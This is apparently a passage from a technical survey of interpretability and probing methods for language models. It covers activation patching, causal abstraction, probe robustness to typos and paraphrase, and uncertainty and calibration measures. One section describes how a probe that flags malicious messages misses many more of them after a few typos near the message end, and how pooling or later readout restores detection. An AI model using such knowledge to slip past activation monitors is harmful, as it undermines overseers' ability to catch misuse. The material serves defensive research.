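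However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some plans or the model doesn't always make them. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts. The diagram of the couplet shows even less, because the researchers pruned the graph and then simplified it by hand. The claim that the line break influences the ending doesn't depend on the graph being complete, because the researchers tested it on the original model. The details of how "grab it" led to "rabbit" depend more on the graph.

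Attribution graphs have spread beyond Anthropic. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### How strong should an edit be?

To suppress a feature in these experiments, Lindsey and colleagues usually set it to a negative multiple of its original strength rather than to zero. In another case, they had to set features to six times their natural strength to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym. Interventions this strong show that the model can respond to a feature in the expected way, but the model may rely on the feature less in ordinary use.

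Patches also differ in strength, so one may change the output more than another simply because it is bigger. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of making patches equally strong in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They took 12 SAE features that affect whether Llama-3.1-8B continues a sentence with "is" or "are", and patched in the difference between the features' values in two sentences. They then recalculated those values with another method that reconstructed the activations at least as well, and checked whether the new patch had the same effect as the original.

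On 304 new inputs, the original patch switched the model to the other sentence's answer 175 times. When the researchers scaled the new patch to the same overall length as the original, it missed 11 of those switches and made one that the original had not. When they scaled it to shift the model's whole next-token distribution by the same amount (measured by KL divergence), the two patches gave the same result on all 304 inputs. When they left "is" and "are" out of that calculation, the new patch missed two of the original's switches. But on 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement.

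A researcher could therefore report that the two patches differ, or that they don't, depending on what the researcher held equal. KL matching has something of an advantage because it sets the strength using the output on the same input being tested. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic for this reason, and they don't take agreement with the original patch as proof that either patch is faithful.

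### Testing a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, is a more demanding test. A researcher writes down the algorithm that the model supposedly follows, matches each variable in the algorithm to part of the model's activations, and checks whether swapping those parts between runs has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

For the film review, let $N$ be −1 if "not" applies to the adjective and +1 otherwise, and let $P$ be +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". The proposed algorithm is

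$$\text{label} = N \times P,$$

where +1 means positive and −1 means negative. Suppose the hypothesis is that certain directions in the activation at the adjective hold $N$. The researcher runs "The film was very good", replaces the part of the activation that supposedly holds $N$ with the same part from "The film was not bad", and lets the model finish. The algorithm now has $N = -1$ and $P = +1$, so it predicts "negative". This is a good test because both original sentences are positive. A patch that merely copied the overall opinion from one to the other would leave the label unchanged.

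Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The choice of sentence pairs affects this score, because a swap that does nothing counts as correct whenever the algorithm predicts no change. If the algorithm predicts no change for half the pairs, an intervention with no effect scores 0.5.

### Editing the structure of an input

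*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests a related hypothesis about how models represent structure. If a model represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. A tensor product representation, which Smolensky introduced in 1987, avoids this by pairing each item (a filler) with its position (a role), such as subject or object. It multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector to get a grid for each pair, then adds up the grids.

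For example, let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" (0, 3), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whereas adding the word vectors gives (2, 4) both times.

The team's method, DISCOVER, looks for this structure in an ordinary model. It fits an equation of the form

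$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

to the model's activations, where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the filler and role vectors, and $W$ and $b$ turn the grid into a vector of the right size. The main experiments used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. The researchers replaced the model's own activations for the input, at every layer, with the equation's approximations. With the best choice of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on all six tasks.

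This shows that the equation preserves the information the model needs, but not that each term has the meaning the researchers gave it. They therefore edited individual terms, by subtracting one filler–role pair and adding another:

$$h' = h - W(f_{\text{old}} \otimes r_{\text{old}}) + W(f_{\text{new}} \otimes r_{\text{new}}).$$

Changing the filler 3 to 8 in "-2 + 3 * -4" should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits change an item's role, which moves the item. After an edit that moves "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model should respond as if the economists were the polite ones. When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective worked in 98.0% of cases and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2%. The average across 31 types of edit on the six tasks was 90.3%.

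The researchers could change a word almost as well by editing the activations at that word alone as by editing every token that should change according to the equation. Editing only the activations at that word worked much less well for moving it. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about structure across the later tokens.

DISCOVER trains its equation only to reproduce activations, so these edits test something the equation was not trained to do. Distributed alignment search, a common way of finding the directions for a causal abstraction, instead trains its mapping to make the swaps succeed. The edits also differ from patching because they don't copy activations from another prompt.

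The results provide less evidence about how the model calculates −34 once the numbers are in their places. The researchers also chose the roles themselves, and the prompts came from templates. McCoy and colleagues interpret the failed edits as a sign that the model follows a symbolic structure only approximately, but the edits may also have failed because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles for some tasks.

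### Backup components

Ablating a component that matters can have little effect if another component takes over. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads in GPT-2 that copy a name from the prompt to the output, other heads did much of the copying instead.

In an invented example, component A adds 2 to the logit difference. Component B adds 2 only if the prompt contains the relevant information and A adds nothing. The rest of the model adds 1.

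| Ablated | A adds | B adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Component A supplied two thirds of the logit difference, but ablating either A or the other component alone changes nothing. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Ablating A and its backup B together reveals A's effect, but a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and backups can come in larger groups. Patching is more efficient in this case. On a corrupted prompt without the relevant information, neither component adds anything and the logit difference is 1. Copying in A's clean output raises the difference to 3, its clean value, for a recovery of 1. Copying in B's clean output, which is 0, leaves it unchanged. Patching therefore shows that A produced the effect on this prompt and that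 B was idle, but only ablation would reveal that B is a backup, so the two methods are best used together.

### Patches through an inactive pathway

Patching can also make something look like a cause of the output when it played no part. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how this can happen when a patch changes an activation along only one direction.

A tiny network can show the problem of identifying which internal value caused an output. It receives a number $x$, computes three internal values $(a, b, c) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2b + c$. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from $c$. Although $a$ also varies with the input, the output doesn't depend on it. Changing $b$ would change the output, but the network always sets $b$ to 0.

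With an input of 5 the internal values $(a, b, c)$ are (5, 0, 5), and with an input of 1 they are (1, 0, 1). Patching the second run along the direction (1, 1, 0), so that its position along that direction matches the first run's, changes its values to (3, 2, 1) and its output to $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The recovery is a perfect 1, although the patch didn't change $c$. Along the patched direction, the runs differed only because of $a$, which has no effect on the output, but the patch also raised $b$ to 2, a value it never otherwise takes.

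Researchers can check for this by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore. In this example, that leaves (0, 1, 0). The two runs don't differ along that direction, so the patch has no effect. The risk is greatest when software searches for the direction with the largest effect, because the search doesn't distinguish this kind of route from the real one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples found in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The first point seems partly right, because a model may spread a variable over several directions, including some that later layers ignore. Failing the check is therefore a reason for suspicion but not proof. Even so, patching alone would still give the wrong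 answer in the tiny network.

### Too many explanations that fit

Even if an explanation passes every test, others may pass too. Méloux and colleagues (2025) investigated this with networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One of their tasks was exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The film review has the same form, because its label is negative when either the adjective is "bad" or "not" applies to it, but not both. A network could compute this by checking that at least one condition holds and that they don't both hold. It could also check for "not good" and for "bad" without "not", and label the review negative if it finds either. The two procedures have different intermediate steps but always give the same label.

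Méloux and colleagues found dozens of circuits that reproduced a single network's behaviour perfectly, and many possible interpretations of each. When they started from algorithms instead, several incompatible ones passed the causal abstraction test on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it. Nobody can list all the competing explanations for a large language model, so their number is unknown.

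One reply, which the researchers themselves discuss, is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. If a developer wants to predict or change a model's behaviour, any circuit that allows this will do. But someone who wants to know whether a model reached a decision by a legitimate route needs to know which of the rival accounts is true. (Work on failures like these has led to a proposal to treat explanations as statistical estimates.)

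Sutter and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme version of the problem. Causal abstraction needs a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the model's activations. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. In an experiment on the Mary-and-John task, language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although they couldn't do the task.

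Like an overly powerful probe, the mapping can perform the computation itself. As long as different inputs produce different activations, it can identify the input and then pick an activation that happens to make the network give the output the algorithm predicts, using the network as little more than a lookup table.

One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, which assumes that models represent their variables linearly. If they don't, a simple mapping could miss an algorithm that the model uses. Sutter and colleagues see no way to decide how complex the mappings can be without assuming something about how models represent information.

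DISCOVER makes such an assumption explicitly, and its equation is restrictive enough that it can fail to fit. On small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, the equation worked nearly perfectly when roles were positions counted from the right, but poorly when they were counted from the left. McCoy and colleagues also withheld some filler–role pairs, such as a particular word as the subject, when training the equation. If the model stored each pair as a separate item, the equation would have no basis for predicting the missing ones. On GPT-OSS, it predicted them well above the baseline for five of the six tasks, the exception being arithmetic. This is good evidence that the model combines items and positions systematically, but it doesn't identify the exact scheme, because the equation includes most other proposals for representing structure in vectors as special cases.

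## Do readings of internal signals survive noisy or degraded input?

Researchers mostly develop these methods on clean text, but *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of the messages people send to language models contain spelling or grammatical errors. If a typo changes a probe's reading, we need to know whether it also changed anything that affects the model's output.

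### Answers, activations and readings

Noise in the input can change the model's answer, its activations and a probe's reading of those activations. Suppose someone types "The film was not goid" instead of "The film was not good", and a probe for negative opinion reads the activation at the last token. The typo changes the tokens the model receives, so the activations will change at least a little. The answer and the probe's reading may each change or stay the same.

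| Answer | Reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The change in the activations made no difference to either |
| Same | Different | The probe is more sensitive to the noise than the model is |
| Different | Same | The signal survived where the probe reads it and a later step went wrong, or the answer never depended on that signal |
| Different | Different | The noise changed what the model represented, or it upset the model and the probe separately |

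The second row is the clearest sign of a bad measurement, but even there the property itself may have changed. For example, the model might represent the negative opinion more weakly and still print "negative".

A linear probe measures only movement along its own direction $w$, so the size of a change in the activations doesn't determine how much the reading changes. Suppose $w$ is (1, 0) and the activation is (0.2, 4), which gives a reading of 0.2. A large change, to (0.2, 1), leaves the reading at 0.2, while a small change, to (−0.2, 4), flips its sign.

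Models also differ in how well their answers withstand typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose. The most accurate model on clean text, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did. Researchers who test a probe on noisy input should therefore compare its readings with the same model's answers.

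### Why typos break position-by-position comparison

Tokenisers usually have a single token for a common word but may split a misspelling into pieces. Suppose a sentence begins "The film was not", with one token per word, and misspelling "film" as "flim" produces two tokens, "fl" and "im". Every later token then moves one position to the right, so comparing the fourth position in the clean and misspelled runs means comparing "not" with "was".

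This affects a common measure of how similar two sets of activations are, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $a$ be a table of activations from the clean run, with one row per token, and $\tilde a$ the same for the noisy run. After subtracting each column's average,

$$\text{CKA}(a, \tilde a) = \frac{\lVert a^\top \tilde a\rVert_F^2}{\lVert a^\top a\rVert_F\,\lVert \tilde a^\top \tilde a\rVert_F},$$

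where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the tokens resemble one another in the same pattern in both runs, and 0 when the two tables are unrelated.

For example, suppose each activation is a single number, 2 at "not" and 0 at every other token. The clean review gives (0, 0, 0, 2, 0). The version with "flim" gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0), and we have to drop the last entry to make the lengths match. CKA is then $0.8^2 / 3.2^2$, or about 0.06, even though the value at every word is unchanged.

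CKA can also stay high when a probe fails. If noise rotates all the activations in the same way, CKA stays at 1, but a probe that reads a fixed direction could stop working completely.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used CKA and several other measures to compare six kinds of corruption on passages from Wikipedia. When they corrupted 30% of the characters, words or tokens, their measures of the effect on GPT-2's output included output divergence, which is the share of the generated text that differs from the clean run, and negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text.

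| Corruption | Output divergence | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.9 |
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.6 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.4 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.4 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.0 |

Random characters changed the generated text most, but random tokens harmed prediction most. The two replacement rates aren't really comparable, because giving each character a 30% chance of being replaced leaves a five-letter word intact only 17% of the time, whereas replacing 30% of the tokens leaves 70% of them intact.

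Inside the model, CKA was lowest for random characters and typos and stayed fairly high for shuffled tokens. Chan and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how much of this reflects a change in what the model represented, because only token replacement and shuffling are sure to keep the number of tokens the same, and they restricted activation patching to those two corruptions. In those tests, restoring an attention head's clean output tended to help prediction more if the head's weights were suited to copying tokens (the rank correlations were 0.74 for replaced tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones). The association held after they accounted for the head's layer and the size of its weights, but it doesn't show that copying was what helped.

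The amount of noise predicted its effect poorly. With replacements at the same positions, GPT-2's negative log-likelihood rose to 8.5 when the tokens were random and to 11.0 when the researchers picked the most damaging ones. All of these models are small or old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, the largest Qwen model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the work on attention heads covered only the smallest GPT-2.

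Another control is to split the same text into different tokens without changing any letters. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does this and compares the results with those for typos, which helps separate the effect of changing the tokens from the effect of changing the spelling.

### How far a typo's effect spreads

David and colleagues measured only typos that kept the number of tokens the same, so that the tokens in the clean and misspelt prompts lined up. They replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 100 prompts and ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on them. At the misspelt token, the activation rotated by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, while its length hardly changed.

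An angle can be turned into a distance. If the clean activation $x$ and the noisy one $x'$ both have length $R$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, then

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert = 2R\sin(\theta/2).$$

Rotations of 43° and 56° therefore move the activation by $0.73R$ and $0.94R$. The distance limits how far the score of a linear probe can change:

$$|w\cdot x' - w\cdot x| \le \lVert w\rVert \cdot 2R\sin(\theta/2).$$

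The score changes by this full amount only if the activation moves exactly along $w$.

Some rotation is inevitable because the model receives a different token. A comparison with correctly spelt replacement words would show how much of the rotation comes from the misspelling.

The typo's effect faded quickly and was below 15% of its original size about 10 tokens after it. Later tokens receive information about the typo only through attention, mixed with information from all the other tokens.

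Many probes read a single activation at the end of the user's message. The rotation there was usually much smaller than at the typo, as these averages from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B show.

| Edit | Tokens between edit and readout | Rotation at readout | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | $0.06R$ |
| Keyboard typo | 10 | 4.7° | $0.08R$ |
| Question mark to full stop | 1 | 7.9° | $0.14R$ |
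| Question mark to slash | 1 | 26.4° | $0.46R$ |
| A different prompt altogether | | 34.6° | $0.59R$ |

According to the paper's discussion, the 43° to 56° rotation occurs at the readout position, but it was measured at the typo. In short messages, rotation at the readout position can come close to those figures because every word is near the end. Changing "France" to "Crance" in "What is the capital of France?" rotated the readout by 44°, but the model still answered "Paris".

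### A small change in AUC and a large change in detection

To test how this affects a probe, the group trained a linear classifier to separate malicious from benign messages, using the last-layer activation at the end of each message. The messages came from 29 public datasets. The group then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test message, mostly near the end, such as a typo in the last word, a misplaced capital or a missing full stop.

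With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the probe detected 97.4% of malicious messages without the edits and 85.4% with them, so it missed more than five times as many. Its ranking of the messages barely worsened, however, with AUROC falling from 0.998 to 0.9925.

Both figures can be right. Suppose the scores of 12% of the malicious messages fall from above nearly all the benign scores to just below the top 5% of them. Each of these messages still outranks 95% of the benign ones, so AUC falls by only about $0.12 \times 0.05 = 0.006$. But a threshold set for 1% false alarms now misses all of them. Lowering the threshold would catch them again but cause more false alarms, so resetting it can't fully undo the loss.

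To check whether the edits affected the model itself, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare a sample of responses. Llama still interpreted at least 98% of the edited prompts in the same way, but only 82% of its responses were substantively the same. In the other cases, the answer changed along with the activations. Not all of the probe's errors, then, occurred while Llama's behaviour stayed the same. They are still errors, because a malicious message with a typo is still malicious.

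### Pooling, noisy training data and reading later

David and colleagues tried several remedies. Some probes combined activations from many tokens by averaging them, learning how much weight to give each one, or taking the highest scores. They also trained the original linear probe on text with similar errors.

The last remedy was to read the activation later. The software adds a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message, reads the activation at the end of it, and discards the passage before the model writes its answer. By the end of the passage, the effect of a typo has mostly faded. The probe has to be retrained for the new position, but the extra computation takes less than 4 milliseconds for a single request.

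The table shows how many percentage points the detection rate drops at a 1% false alarm rate. The second column is for inputs with the edits described above, and the third is for inputs with a typo in every second word.

| Probe | A few edits near the end | Typos throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small network, average over the message | 0.3 | 16.8 |
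| Learned weights over the message | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest scores over the message | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Linear, trained on noisy text | 3.7 | not reported |
| Linear, read after the added passage | 0.6 | not reported |

The position of the errors mattered more than their number for the original probe, with a few edits near the end doing more harm than typos in half the words. A more powerful classifier didn't help. A small neural network given the same single token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe.

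Pooling fixed the failures caused by errors near the end of the message but only reduced those caused by errors throughout it. A plain average over the whole message did worst on errors throughout, because it can't give less weight to damaged tokens. Reading later looks like the best of the simple fixes, and it also raised detection on clean text from 97.4% to 99.3%. However, its reported tests used edits near the end of the message, where the extra distance should help most. The comparison of probes also covered only one layer of one model.

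### Datasets the probe has not seen

All of those results come from test messages drawn from the same datasets as the training messages. When the researchers left one dataset out of the training and tested on it, the probes did much worse even without added typos, with AUC falling from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. The linear probe's detection rate averaged 38.9% at a 1% false alarm rate, even with the threshold reset for each new dataset. At the usual threshold of 0.5, all five types of probe wrongly flagged at least 97% of the examples in one dataset of harmless conversations about using software tools.

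The linear probe then lost only another 3.5 points on average when typos were added, but it was already doing poorly on several of these datasets. On the two where it still worked well, it lost 8 and 11 points, about as much as before. Reading after the added passage raised the average detection rate on clean text to just 47.2%, so this fix for typos evidently does not solve the problem of unfamiliar data.

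Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found the same weakness in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They trained over 2,000 probes on data that was progressively less like the test data. To score a probe, they rejected answers in order of its estimated uncertainty and tracked the quality of the answers that remained:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

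Here AUC is the area under the curve of remaining quality, so a perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when its training data came from the same dataset as the test, 0.46 when it came from a range of other datasets, and 0.32 when it came from a single dataset for a different task. A probe on the last layer was nearly as good when trained on the same dataset (0.54), but fell to 0.26 and 0.18 in the other two cases. Averaging activations over the answer also held up better than reading one token. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have little reason to notice that either choice matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also struggle with long documents and conversations with several turns.

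The information hadn't disappeared from the activations. When Stacey and colleagues trained new linear probes on each dataset, these still worked, so it was the relation between the activations and correctness that had changed. One account of such changes, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) mentions in connection with truth probes, is that a new context rotates and rescales the relevant direction. Suppose the averages for true and false statements are a distance $g$ apart, and the line between them now makes an angle $\varphi$ with a probe of length 1 trained in the old context. The gap between the probe's average scores is

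$$g\cos\varphi.$$

At 60° the gap is half its original size, at 90° it is zero, and beyond 90° the probe reverses true and false. A new probe could still separate the statements as well as before. Poulis and colleagues saw something close to the 90° case when they put a question before a simple fact.

### Misspelt, translated and reworded statements

A probe may fail on noisy text only because the direction it learned from the original text no longer applies. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*) tested the activations themselves by training new truth probes on each kind of altered text. They used ten models and altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and machine translation into French and Spanish.

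Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, was the measure of how unusual each altered dataset was. On simple true and false statements, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. AUC also fell for the other models and datasets, even on questions that the model answered correctly, and retraining the probes didn't prevent the loss.

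The researchers also asked the model directly whether each statement was true and compared the probabilities of the two answers. This measure declined more steeply than the probes did (a standardised slope of −0.64, against −0.43 for the linear probe). The activations seem to have kept some information about truth that was no longer reflected in the model's answers.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar wording, but their results better support a narrower claim. Their probes read only the last token of each statement, and other tokens may have kept more of the information. Noise can also change whether a statement is true. A single typo turns "Paris is in France" into "Paros is in France", which is false because Paros is a Greek island. Some of the loss may therefore come from the text rather than the model.

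Research on paraphrases gives mixed results, mostly because the paraphrases differ so much. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied an "honesty" direction in models that had been trained to answer incorrectly. In all five models, the direction's AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but 0.52 to 0.59, close to guessing, when the questions were reworded or restructured. The direction wasn't refitted, so the information may have survived along a different direction.

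Probes for correct answers did much better in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), with an AUC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions. But this test was far easier, because the paraphrases only added phrases such as "Simply put," to the original answers. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) used freer paraphrases written by a language model and reported that several measures of confidence remained stable. That comparison used one score for each set of paraphrases, so changes in the readings of individual statements could have cancelled out.

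### Noticing an error and recovering from it

A model can also register that its input is damaged and still give a worse answer. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) compares two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, each with an ordinary model of similar size, under 32 kinds and levels of noise. A diffusion model starts with a blank answer and fills it in over many steps, so it can use the text on both sides of a gap.

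Corrupting the input lowered accuracy in every model. On school mathematics problems, the diffusion model LLaDA fell from 62.5% to an average of 43.4%, and its ordinary counterpart, LLaMA-3-8B, from 46.0% to 24.5%. Linear probes at the best layer could still tell corrupted tokens from clean ones with over 93% accuracy in all four models. But the diffusion models' confidence stayed at 0.93 or higher under the heaviest noise, even as their accuracy collapsed.

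Yadav and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encode the corruption properly and go wrong later, when they generate the answer. However, a probe can detect that "goid" is misspelt even when the model has failed to work out that it means "good". Misspellings also tend to produce unusual tokens, so a classifier that saw only the text might do well too. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their probe is correlational, but they conclude that the probing proves where the failure lies. A better test would probe for the intended word, then patch in the activation from the clean input to see whether the answer recovers.

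The researchers also tried to repair the prompts by masking suspicious tokens and having the diffusion model fill them in again. None of the five versions gave a clear improvement, which they consider further evidence that the problem lies in generation. But a perfect repair would restore the clean prompt and therefore the clean accuracy, so the failure mainly shows that the repairs were poor. The spell-checker version, for instance, also replaced valid names and mathematical variables.

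### Noise in the weights

Damage to the model itself raises the same problem. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to read activations from many layers and estimate how often a partly trained model will solve a given problem, without running the full test. To imitate a failed training run, they added random noise to every weight of OLMo3-7B, scaled to the typical size of the surrounding weights.

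| Relative noise | Actual average score | Probe's prediction | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.776 |
| 0.2 | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.760 |

The noise hardly affected how well the probe separated problems the model usually solves from those it usually doesn't, but the predicted score fell by only 0.06 while the real score fell by 0.21. This may be because the probe estimates each problem's difficulty partly from its wording. Hard problems stay harder than easy ones when the weights are damaged, so the probe would still rank problems about as well but underestimate the drop in the score.

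Liu and colleagues propose using the probe, which takes little compute, as an early warning of serious damage. Its predicted score did fall along with the model's real score, but an alarm set to go off when the predicted score dropped by 0.1 would not have gone off even after the model lost two fifths of its real score.

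## How much do a model's answers and confidence reveal about its internal state?

Most of the experiments so far needed a model's activations, which the companies behind the leading chatbots don't release. Users of those models see only text and, in some cases, token probabilities. How much these reveal depends on what information the model discards while producing its answer.

### From activations to a single token

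Llama-3.1-8B uses a final activation of 4,096 numbers to choose a single token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, about as much as one of those 4,096 numbers in the usual 16-bit format. The token probabilities preserve far more of the final activation, but they leave out any information in earlier layers that didn't reach it.

Different internal states can produce the same text. Suppose a model labels two film reviews, and the logit for "negative" is higher than the logit for "positive" by 0.1 on the first review and by 5 on the second. Software that always picks the top token prints "negative" both times.

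In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report an extreme case. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, although half of the conclusions didn't follow, so its answers alone suggested that it couldn't tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated the two with an AUROC of 0.964.

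### Four signals in the output

The first signal is the probability of the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}).$$

Every extra token can only lower this product, so researchers often take the geometric mean to avoid penalising long answers.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible next tokens:

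$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0 if one token is certain, 0.37 if two tokens have probabilities of 88% and 12%, and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. Each token in a long answer has its own entropy, and *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) scores a stretch of text by its highest token entropy.

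The other two signals need only text. One is agreement: ask the same question several times and see whether the answers match. The other is stated confidence, where the model writes something like "90% sure". That number is generated text like any other, so nothing forces it to match the token probabilities. (Stated reasons raise separate problems.)

A method called P(True) falls in between. It shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the token "True". *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) notes that people without access to probabilities can use the model's verdict instead.

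### Grouping answers by meaning

All of the token-based scores mix uncertainty about a fact with uncertainty about how to phrase it. If a model has little uncertainty about a fact but could phrase it in many ways, each phrasing gets a low probability. The fact can also be uncertain when the phrasing is predictable. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", most of the tokens are predictable whatever the model represents about Australia, so averaging over all of them hides uncertainty in the one or two that name the city.

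Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to separate the two. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it, the method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures the spread across groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model usually judges. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the probability of a group is its share of the samples:

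$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\text{answers in group } k}{\text{all answers}}.$$

Here are ten invented answers to "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Meaning | Answers sampled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (3), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (1) | 0.6 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (2), "It's Sydney" (1) | 0.3 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 0.1 |

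The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90.$$

Treating the six wordings as six different answers would give an entropy of 1.70, so nearly half of the apparent uncertainty came from differences in phrasing. If all ten answers had meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would have been 0 regardless of wording.

Semantic entropy would also be 0 if all ten answers had been Sydney. It measures whether the model keeps giving the same answer, so it can't catch an error the model makes consistently. It is also harder to apply to agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that someone has to define when two actions are equivalent, and that runs may differ because the environment changed.

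### When 90% should mean 90%

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

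| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.05 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 |

$$\text{ECE} = 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.115.$$

This model is overconfident, but its confidence is still useful because its more confident answers are right more often. A model that got the same 72 answers right and assigned 72% confidence to every answer would have an ECE of 0, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank answers, which AUROC measures, and a single adjustment to the confidence scores can often fix calibration without changing the ranking.

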